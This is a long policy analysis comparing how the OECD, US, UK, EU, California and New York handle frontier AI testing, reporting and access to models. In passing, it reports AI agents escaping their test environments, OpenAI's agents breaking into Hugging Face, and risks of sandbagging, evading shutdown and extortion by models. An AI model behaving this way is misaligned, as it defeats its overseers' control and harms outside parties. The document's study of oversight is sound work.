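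Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. Their findings suggest that the reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and only one concentrated on models. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most did not clearly separate what the company already did from what it planned or was trying out, and they rarely included figures such as error rates or benchmark scores.

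Part of the cause was the wording of the questions, many of which amounted to "Does your organization do X?". Bogen and colleagues point out that the OECD meant the framework to document how organizations approach risk, not to measure how well their methods work. On this view, the scores are missing because the questionnaire was designed for a different purpose from the one Christoph has in mind.

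### Version 2.0 and the latest count

On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI now answer questions suited to their role. The new version also covers AI agents, and companies can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them in full. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says the seven sections remain, but some questions differ and multiple-choice answers have replaced some of the free text.

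More than 50 organizations pledged to complete the new questionnaire. By late November 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* listed 35 reports from the new round, 31 of them published on 2 October. Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI had filed as pledged. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank had also pledged but had not yet filed. Anthropic had filed, though it is not on the OECD's published list of pledges. One American report is listed without a name and is probably Google's. Neither Meta nor xAI appears by name on either list.

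If the unnamed entry is Google's, 16 of the 25 first-round filers had reported again. Ten of the 35 new reports came from France, which had none in the first round. France held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris.

The OECD plans another review, based on reports it received by 1 September 2026, but had apparently not published it by late November. The review should show whether the new format has made the answers easier to compare, which matters more for a common report than the number of filers.

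### What a regulator could learn from two reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed on 15 April 2025, under the first version. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the fuller of the two. It describes the capability levels in the company's safety framework. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it further. This is a trigger evaluation, and a regulator can see from the report what kind of decision follows from a result. OpenAI also says it worked with the American and British government institutes and with two independent testing organizations, METR and Apollo. Before it released GPT-4o, more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested successive versions of the model.

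Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly refers readers to other documents. The section on identifying and evaluating risks has eight questions. Anthropic answered seven by referring readers to the Transparency Hub on its website, and the eighth with "yes". Elsewhere, the report refers readers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes that model's tests and safeguards.

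The next table compares their answers about testing with Christoph's template.

| Item | What the OECD asked | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Nothing | GPT-4o and o1, as examples | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, through its system card |
| Tester and access | Whether outside experts help, and how | Names of testers; red-teamers had several versions of GPT-4o over some months | Reference to the Transparency Hub |
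| Elicitation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Statistics | Whether the company uses risk measures | Kinds of measure, but no values | Reference to the Transparency Hub |
| Hazards covered | How the company classifies risks | Chemical, biological and cyber risks, and models acting on their own, among others | Reference to the Transparency Hub |
| Known limits | Caveats about the measures | Some risks are hard to put into numbers; scores may need rechecking as a model changes | Reference to the Transparency Hub |

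Neither regulator in the earlier example could decide anything about a particular model from these reports. The regulator in Tokyo needs the success rate over ten attempts, the one in Canberra needs the rate for a single attempt, and the companies give neither. The regulators could still use the reports to find out which outside testers to contact and which documents to request. That would help a small agency that has never dealt with either company, but it would not replace a test.

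A regulator that follows the references will probably find much more in the system cards. If so, the system card is the document that needs a common format, because each company decides what to put in it. The pages that the references lead to can also change. Many of Anthropic's answers lead to its *Voluntary Commitments*, a part of the Transparency Hub that the company can revise whenever it likes. A regulator that followed the link a year later might read something quite different from what was there when Anthropic filed.

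Bogen and colleagues noticed a similar habit among developers of large models generally. Companies under intense public scrutiny had the resources to answer in detail, but they sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies and relied on documents they had already published. A company that has written a long system card has little reason to summarize it for a questionnaire that the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates will take three or four hours.

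Both companies have since filed again. The multiple-choice answers in version 2.0 should be easier to compare, but none of the OECD's announced changes would require a developer to give a score for a particular model version.

### Whether the questionnaire could become the common report

An obvious objection is that no company has to file. When Bogen and colleagues counted the reports, they found that fewer than half of the 17 organizations that helped design the questionnaire had submitted one. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could consider good reports when they buy AI systems or award funding. The OECD can also remove a company from its list if it has not reported for more than a year. These are weak incentives for a developer that is already selling as much as it can. A stronger reply is that a government could make the voluntary international format compulsory under its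 own law, without the other governments' permission. It could require developers to file the report much as the EU already expects one on each of the most powerful models.

A harder problem is that companies report on themselves. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff check that a company comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, although the OECD may remove a company found to have given false information. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. This would bring the questionnaire closer to Christoph's template.

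Naming an outside tester would not be enough, however, if the company controls what readers learn about the tester's findings. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, including excerpts from outside testers' reports. A regulator would therefore want to hear from the testers directly, or at least have them confirm that the company's summary is fair.

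The OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", and it does not endorse the companies or certify that they follow the code. This is a serious drawback for anyone hoping that one approval would count everywhere. It matters much less if governments share a report but decide separately, because Tokyo and Canberra need only accurate information that each can judge for itself, not the OECD's opinion of the model.

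The lack of test results is a deeper problem because the OECD's own rules contribute to it. The OECD publishes every report in full and forbids companies from including confidential or sensitive information. A developer that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon could hardly explain in such a report which steps the model helped with, yet a regulator would want to know this before deciding on safeguards. Bogen and colleagues suggest layered reports, with a plain summary for the public and a technical annex for experts. For trigger evaluations, the annex would have to be confidential and go only to regulators. The OECD already reserves the right to request non-public information from companies, but its staff do not assess what they receive. A regulator in Canberra would also need some way to obtain the annex.

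The framework also seems to be moving away from this use. When the OECD announced version 2.0, it said the changes would extend the framework beyond large model developers, and it emphasized small and medium-sized firms. The new filers include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. Their reports may be useful to customers, but neither company is likely to build a model that triggers a legal duty because it can attack computer networks. Questions simple enough for all these organizations to answer will tend to be too general for a regulator deciding about one model.

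However, version 2.0 already asks developers different questions than it asks companies that only use AI. The OECD could add an annex for developers of the most capable models, based on the items in Christoph's template. Railway companies and schools would not have to fill it in. Some large developers might support this. Microsoft helped to write version 2.0 through an informal task force and says it wants reporting to work across countries. Others may be less keen. In interviews by researchers at the University of Tokyo, companies that had filed objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports, and Bogen and colleagues think firms may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

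## The case for each government testing for itself

A common report can contain only what testers are willing to share, and the facts that matter most about a dangerous model are the ones governments are least willing to send abroad. Some people conclude that each government should run its own tests, or at least keep a team that could run them.

The Trump administration takes the firmest position, wanting American officials to test American models before any foreign government does. The British argument is more about keeping the ability to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think some uses of AI in critical national infrastructure will need "sovereign assurance", meaning domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, would certify them. When the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million in October 2026, Narayan said Britain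 "must have the capabilities to protect its people", according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. None of them argues that a government should ignore foreign results.

### Tests that depend on secrets

Suppose a government's weapons scientists know that most amateurs who try to make a certain weapon fail at the same step. The best test of a model would be to ask it for help with that step. But anyone who read the questions would learn which step mattered, so the scientists could not publish them and might not show them even to an ally. A foreign regulator would then receive a score from a test it could not examine.

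American federal testing relies heavily on this kind of secrecy. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the federal government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". Because the order rules out compulsory licensing, this is not quite a trigger evaluation, but the result still affects how the government treats the model. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention foreign governments.

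A month earlier, on 5 May, CAISI had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments. A foreign institute could not easily repeat a classified test, because it would need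 the same secrets as well as the same model.

This argument is strong for tests involving weapons and cyberattacks, but it gives no reason to repeat a test whose questions and methods are open. Governments can also keep more secret than they need to. At a meeting in August, the administration told several companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Companies worried that firms outside the meeting would not know enough to take part, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the EU, where a published law sets out the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models. The commentary accepts that some criteria must stay classified but suggests that governments could develop parts of them together.

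### What a second tester adds

Outside testers find problems that developers miss. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, reports that CAISI said its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities, which the companies later patched. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. This is good evidence for having one government tester but weaker evidence for a second, because in neither example did one government find a flaw that another had missed.

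The value of a second tester depends on how differently it works. Suppose one tester misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a second tester is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, both will miss the ability only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if they share a method, and half of the first tester's misses happen because that method cannot detect the ability at all, the second tester will repeat that half. Both will then miss the ability about 11% of the time, and adding a third tester with the same method would reduce the chance that all of them miss it only to about 10%.

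Harmonizing methods therefore risks giving testers the same blind spots. Several other national institutes and some independent evaluators already use Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope it will become the industry standard. A fault in it could affect many results at once, although testers can write very different tests with the same software. However, the calculation supports using different methods, not necessarily having different governments do the testing. Two teams in one country that worked in different ways might catch more problems than two governments that followed the same manual.

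More testers also produce more false alarms. If five governments each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a harmless model dangerous, the developer would face at least one such finding about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). Supporters of separate tests can reply that missing a dangerous model could kill people in several countries, which is worse than delaying a harmless product in one.

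### Who answers for a mistake

Ministers answer to their own voters for a disaster, even if they relied on a foreign testing institute that those voters cannot hold to account. If a model that American testers had considered safe helped someone attack British hospitals, the British government would have to explain why it had relied on the American tests.

The European Commission has already had to depend on others for information about AI incidents. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, discussed several incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments and said the Commission had learned of some of them from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies had filed reports, but these were incomplete, partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents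 were doing. This supports outside scrutiny of developers more than it supports national testing, since a British or American tester could also have helped by promptly telling the Commission what it knew.

A government that relies on someone else's test also relies on the tester's judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that people have to decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers now make these decisions by their own criteria and need not disclose them as decisions. A government that runs its own test can make them itself. Martino Lena proposes a less drastic step, a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. This is closer to the common report.

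A government can also take responsibility for a decision without producing all the evidence. Ministers rely on foreign laboratories' studies whenever they approve a pesticide under the OECD's system. They still need staff who can tell a good study from a bad one, and evaluators who only read other people's reports may gradually lose that skill. This is a good reason for a country to have a team that tests some models, but not for that team to test every model for every danger.

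### Jobs and head starts

Governments also have economic reasons to test at home, regardless of whether foreign results are reliable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the British organizations that check AI systems have created 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The British government has calculated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. A rule that power companies must hire British evaluators would help these firms even if French ones were just as good.

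American policy mixes security with national advantage. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says its testing agreements help the government understand both what AI can do and the state of international competition. The June order is meant to strengthen American computer systems against attack and to enhance "our global AI dominance". A 30-day review could serve both aims by giving agencies time to fix weaknesses that the model finds and by giving some American companies, chosen as trusted partners, a head start over foreign rivals.

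The government may also influence who those partners are. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's approval for their lists of early users. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies take part voluntarily.

Asking what would satisfy the government is one way to separate the two kinds of reason. Better security at a foreign institute should help if the government worries that the institute might leak a model, but it will make no difference if the government wants its own companies to have the model first.

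### The dispute over British access

The US government had shown in June that it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by suspending access for every customer, according to RUSI. The administration lifted the block after weeks of negotiations.

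In September Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, only to a set of American organizations. In a letter to a parliamentary committee published that month, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

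On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that it was acting this way "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official called it "our policy with every new frontier model".

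On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), also citing the Telegraph, adds that the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October Narayan said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

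The evidence for these events varies in quality.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 in September | On the record, in its letter. Anthropic also announced that only American organizations had the model |
| The White House asked the two companies to hold models back | Unnamed sources. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
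| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico's report |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | An inference. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating wider access with the American government |
| OpenAI withheld a model | No particular model named in these reports |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph's report. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment to Reuters |
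| UK AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon | On the record, from Narayan |

CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes the sourcing for Politico's report, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports the British official's confirmation. Because an American and a British official both describe the request, it very probably happened, though its details are less certain.

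Butcher, for example, writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Bloomberg reported on 10 September, two weeks before Politico's story, that Britain did not have the model. Butcher can be right only if Washington made its request, or Anthropic knew of the policy, well before the policy became public. A policy covering "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with that model first.

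Narayan's announcement also doesn't confirm that Britain regained the access it had lost. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but he did not list every model it had or confirm that it had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that Britain lost access to anything beyond that model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but by then Britain had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least a month.

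A country that had agreed to rely on UK AISI's results would have had none for Mythos 5.1. Recognition depends on the tester's access to the model, and the developer's home government can interfere with that access. Testing for oneself has the same weakness. Bloomberg calls UK AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but its money and skill were no use without the model. Unlike the United States, Britain cannot be fairly confident of being able to test American models for itself.

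A recognition agreement might have helped if it had obliged Washington to share its results while Britain waited. Such an obligation looks unlikely now, since that same week Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

A policy of testing in America first could delay British tests, though it would not prevent them. Suppose the American review takes the full 30 days and UK AISI then needs four weeks. The developer would have to wait about two months or release the model before the British had finished. A company with competitors close behind it would be tempted to release early.

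### What access the European Union has had

The EU has a legal power to demand access that Britain lacks, yet it has generally received these models later. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to the first version of Mythos. UK AISI had already been able to test Mythos directly.

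The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It started by asking for information, and sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and followed up in November with specific questions about incidents.

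The models themselves went to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed giving it access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides spent much of that time negotiating what kind of access ENISA would get, and that the American restrictions complicated the talks. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. These reports describe tests by ENISA, not by the AI Office.

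UK AISI tested Astra before release, and ENISA received it afterwards. European law may partly explain such delays. A Commission official said the EU would not apply the AI Act's rules while a developer was still testing a model, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official made an exception for a model that escapes its test environment and affects the European market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On this reading, the AI Office usually cannot compel access before release. UK AISI can get access earlier, but only if the developer invites it.

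RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Its findings could lead to a fine. A testing body that cannot impose penalties may therefore see more than one that can, at least when access is voluntary. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena. These teams could see models much earlier, but they would need the cooperation of companies based mainly in the United States.

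### Repeated costs, extra copies and countries without testers

Even one government's tests can slow a release. When CAISI announced its agreements in May, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that innovation could "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take no more than "a few days or a few weeks". Five separate reviews would add to these worries.

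Supporters can reply that governments could test at the same time, each covering only the dangers it has special knowledge of. But governments could not test simultaneously as long as Washington insisted on going first.

Security is another difficulty, because every new tester adds people who can use a dangerous model and read the results. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would protect any model it received, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, according to Butcher. If he is right, a government site would still give thieves another target, though a well-protected one might not be the weakest.

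Testers can avoid making another copy of the model by using it on the developer's computers. RUSI suggests limiting access to what each test requires and ending it at a fixed time. This works well for open tests. A classified test is harder, because the government would have to either send secret questions to a company's computers, which exposes them, or bring the model into its own secure facility, which creates another copy. The strongest reason for separate tests is that some of them depend on secrets, but those are also the hardest to run without extra copies.

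Many countries cannot test AI models themselves, but larger countries can help them build the ability. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Britain and Norway said on 12 November that they would explore sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. They did not promise Norway access to models or to the results of British tests.

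Smaller countries could also pool their efforts. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint call by 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, for measures to control the most advanced models. Britain did not sign it. If such a group set up a joint testing team, that would be a form of recognition within the group, because each member would rely largely on other countries' experts, though it would have a say in who they were and what they tested.

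A small country with some expertise can still test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because their developers publish the weights. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards these models. Many popular ones are Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national AI programme is building on.

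## What the European Union and American states require developers to test

Whether a government should accept foreign tests depends partly on what its own law requires developers to test. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the most powerful models, but none specifies a test or a passing score. Developers decide how much dangerous ability is too much. European officials can challenge that decision, while state officials can mostly only check that the developer keeps to it.

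### Which models the European law covers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their most advanced abilities could cause harm across the European market. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception.

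The Commission can also designate a model that took less computation to train, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the factors it considers, including the model's size, its training data, how many businesses and people use it, and its results on benchmarks and other evaluations.

A test can therefore help bring a model under the law. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is as good as the leading models at breaking into computer networks. The Commission could designate it. The annex does not require the evidence to come from a European tester, so a published result from UK AISI could count towards the decision, though the Commission would also have to consider the other factors.

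The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code expected these duties to fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based partly on capability. Such thresholds might target the law better, but whether a developer had to run evaluations would then depend partly on evaluation results, so any disagreement about test methods would also become a disagreement about whom the law covers.

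Once a model is in this class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not specify which protocols count as standardized, and Europe's harmonized standards are still in preparation. For now, the Code of Practice provides the detail.

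### What developers promise under the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to convince the Commission in some other way. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories always have to consider four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
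- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

They also have to look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and choose evaluations for each that suit the model. The European Commission's chapter gives sets of questions, practical tasks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies as examples, and requires some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials", stand-in tests for knowledge that a developer may not be allowed to see. Two developers could meet these requirements with quite different tests for biological weapons risks.

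The requirements on elicitation are stricter. Testers have to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could. If criminals would probably give the model hacking tools and let it try a thousand times, a tester who only typed in a few questions would not meet this requirement. Testers also have to reproduce the tools and software customers are likely to use, and to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

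Testing teams need enough access, computing power and time, and the chapter gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Where appropriate, they should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which the chapter defines as going beyond best practice, so the requirements become harder to meet as the field advances. A test that was good enough in January might not be by autumn, which is another reason to put an expiry date on any result that governments share.

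Signatories must then compare the results with their own limits. For each of the four listed dangers, a developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It describes in advance the safeguards each tier would require. The limits must also include a safety margin for mistakes such as weak elicitation. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Because the results can trigger these duties, this is a trigger evaluation in the full sense, although the developer sets the limits.

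### Outside evaluators and the report to the AI Office

Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. A public call that stays open for 20 working days can count as a proper search. The second exception could apply often where evaluators are scarce, but signatories that rely on it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

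An evaluator needs good information security and experience with both the relevant risk and model testing. It must not depend on the developer financially or otherwise, which could be a problem for a small testing firm with one large client. The chapter does not require evaluators to be European or accredited, so an American firm could do the work, and apparently UK AISI could too.

The developer must then give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report covers nearly everything in Christoph's template. It describes the versions of the model, the tests and how the testers scored them, the elicitation, and the access that inside and outside testers had. It also includes all results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. The chapter does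 not expressly require a success count for every task, though the regulators in the earlier example needed those counts to apply their different limits.

The developer also has to explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It updates the report when something undermines the explanation, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. So the EU already receives a much better report than the OECD does, at least from developers that have signed.

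Other governments do not receive the report. The AI Office must protect confidential information, and the public gets at most a summary. The developer itself could send the report to the Japanese or Australian government, perhaps with some parts removed. Even the AI Office may not see everything, because a developer can leave out what its own country's national security laws require it to withhold. If CAISI ran a classified test on an American model, for example, the AI Office might never see the result.

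The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself only when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model. The law's provision on requests to reduce risk refers to an Article 92 evaluation, so a British finding could prompt an investigation but probably could not replace one.

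The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million.

### How California makes a company's own promises binding

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It took effect in January 2026. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Computation used for later fine-tuning and other major changes counts towards the total. Most of the testing duties apply only to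 large developers, which with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The higher threshold excludes many models that the European law covers. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. By that count, the European threshold covers about six times as many models as the higher one. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep their training computation secret.

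SB 53 does not directly order anyone to run a test. It works through documents that the developer writes:

1. The developer publishes a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and what safeguards follow.
2. It must comply with this framework.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and says how far outside evaluators were involved.
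4. If it breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary trigger evaluation legally binding but does not set the trigger. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to apply extra safeguards to any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If its new model solves 30% and the developer releases it without the safeguards, the attorney general could sue. If the framework had set the threshold at 40%, the same release would have been lawful.

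The Act also does not expressly forbid a developer from raising a threshold in its framework after seeing a bad score, though the developer must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Public criticism may be a stronger deterrent than the law. The penalty is small compared with European fines. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue.

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, and government bodies can then check their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this general approach because developers have much of the technical expertise and rules written too early could lock in bad policies. But the Act gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model. The office reviews reports of serious incidents and, normally every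 three months, receives summaries of risks from models that developers use internally. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

According to CSIS, the legislature amended the bill in July 2025 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but removed the requirement before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators and to what extent. They can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years.

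### Dangers that look alike in the two laws

SB 53 and the European Code both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but their definitions differ in ways that affect what a tester has to do, so one set of tests may not serve both.

For weapons of mass destruction, SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It excludes information that people could find in a similar form without using an AI model, so a tester needs to know what the model adds to an ordinary internet search. The European Code covers anything that significantly lowers the barriers for an attacker or increases the harm an attack could do. A human uplift study that compared people using the model with people using only internet search would provide evidence under both SB 53 and the Code. Exam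 questions might show that a model has expert knowledge without showing how much of that knowledge is already public.

The gap is wider for cyberattacks. California's definition covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, while the European one also covers helping human attackers. If a test showed that a model could not break into a network alone but made a moderately skilled hacker five times faster, the result would matter to the EU. It would not clearly concern a catastrophic risk as California law defines it, unless it suggested that the model could soon work alone.

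California goes further on other crimes by including murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without meaningful oversight. A European test for loss of control might find some of this behaviour, but a developer that looked only for attempts to avoid shutdown could miss a model good at extortion. SB 53 does not list manipulation of the public as a separate danger.

### How New York and Illinois depart from California

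New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a stricter law. Its original version required outside evaluations and covered models that cost more than $100 million in computation, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

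The introductory findings in the New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeat California's remark that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. New York uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as California and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not require developers to hire outside evaluators. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

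New York's law differs from California's mainly in its rules on matters other than testing. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act also has a section on rulemaking, so New York's detailed requirements could diverge further from California's.

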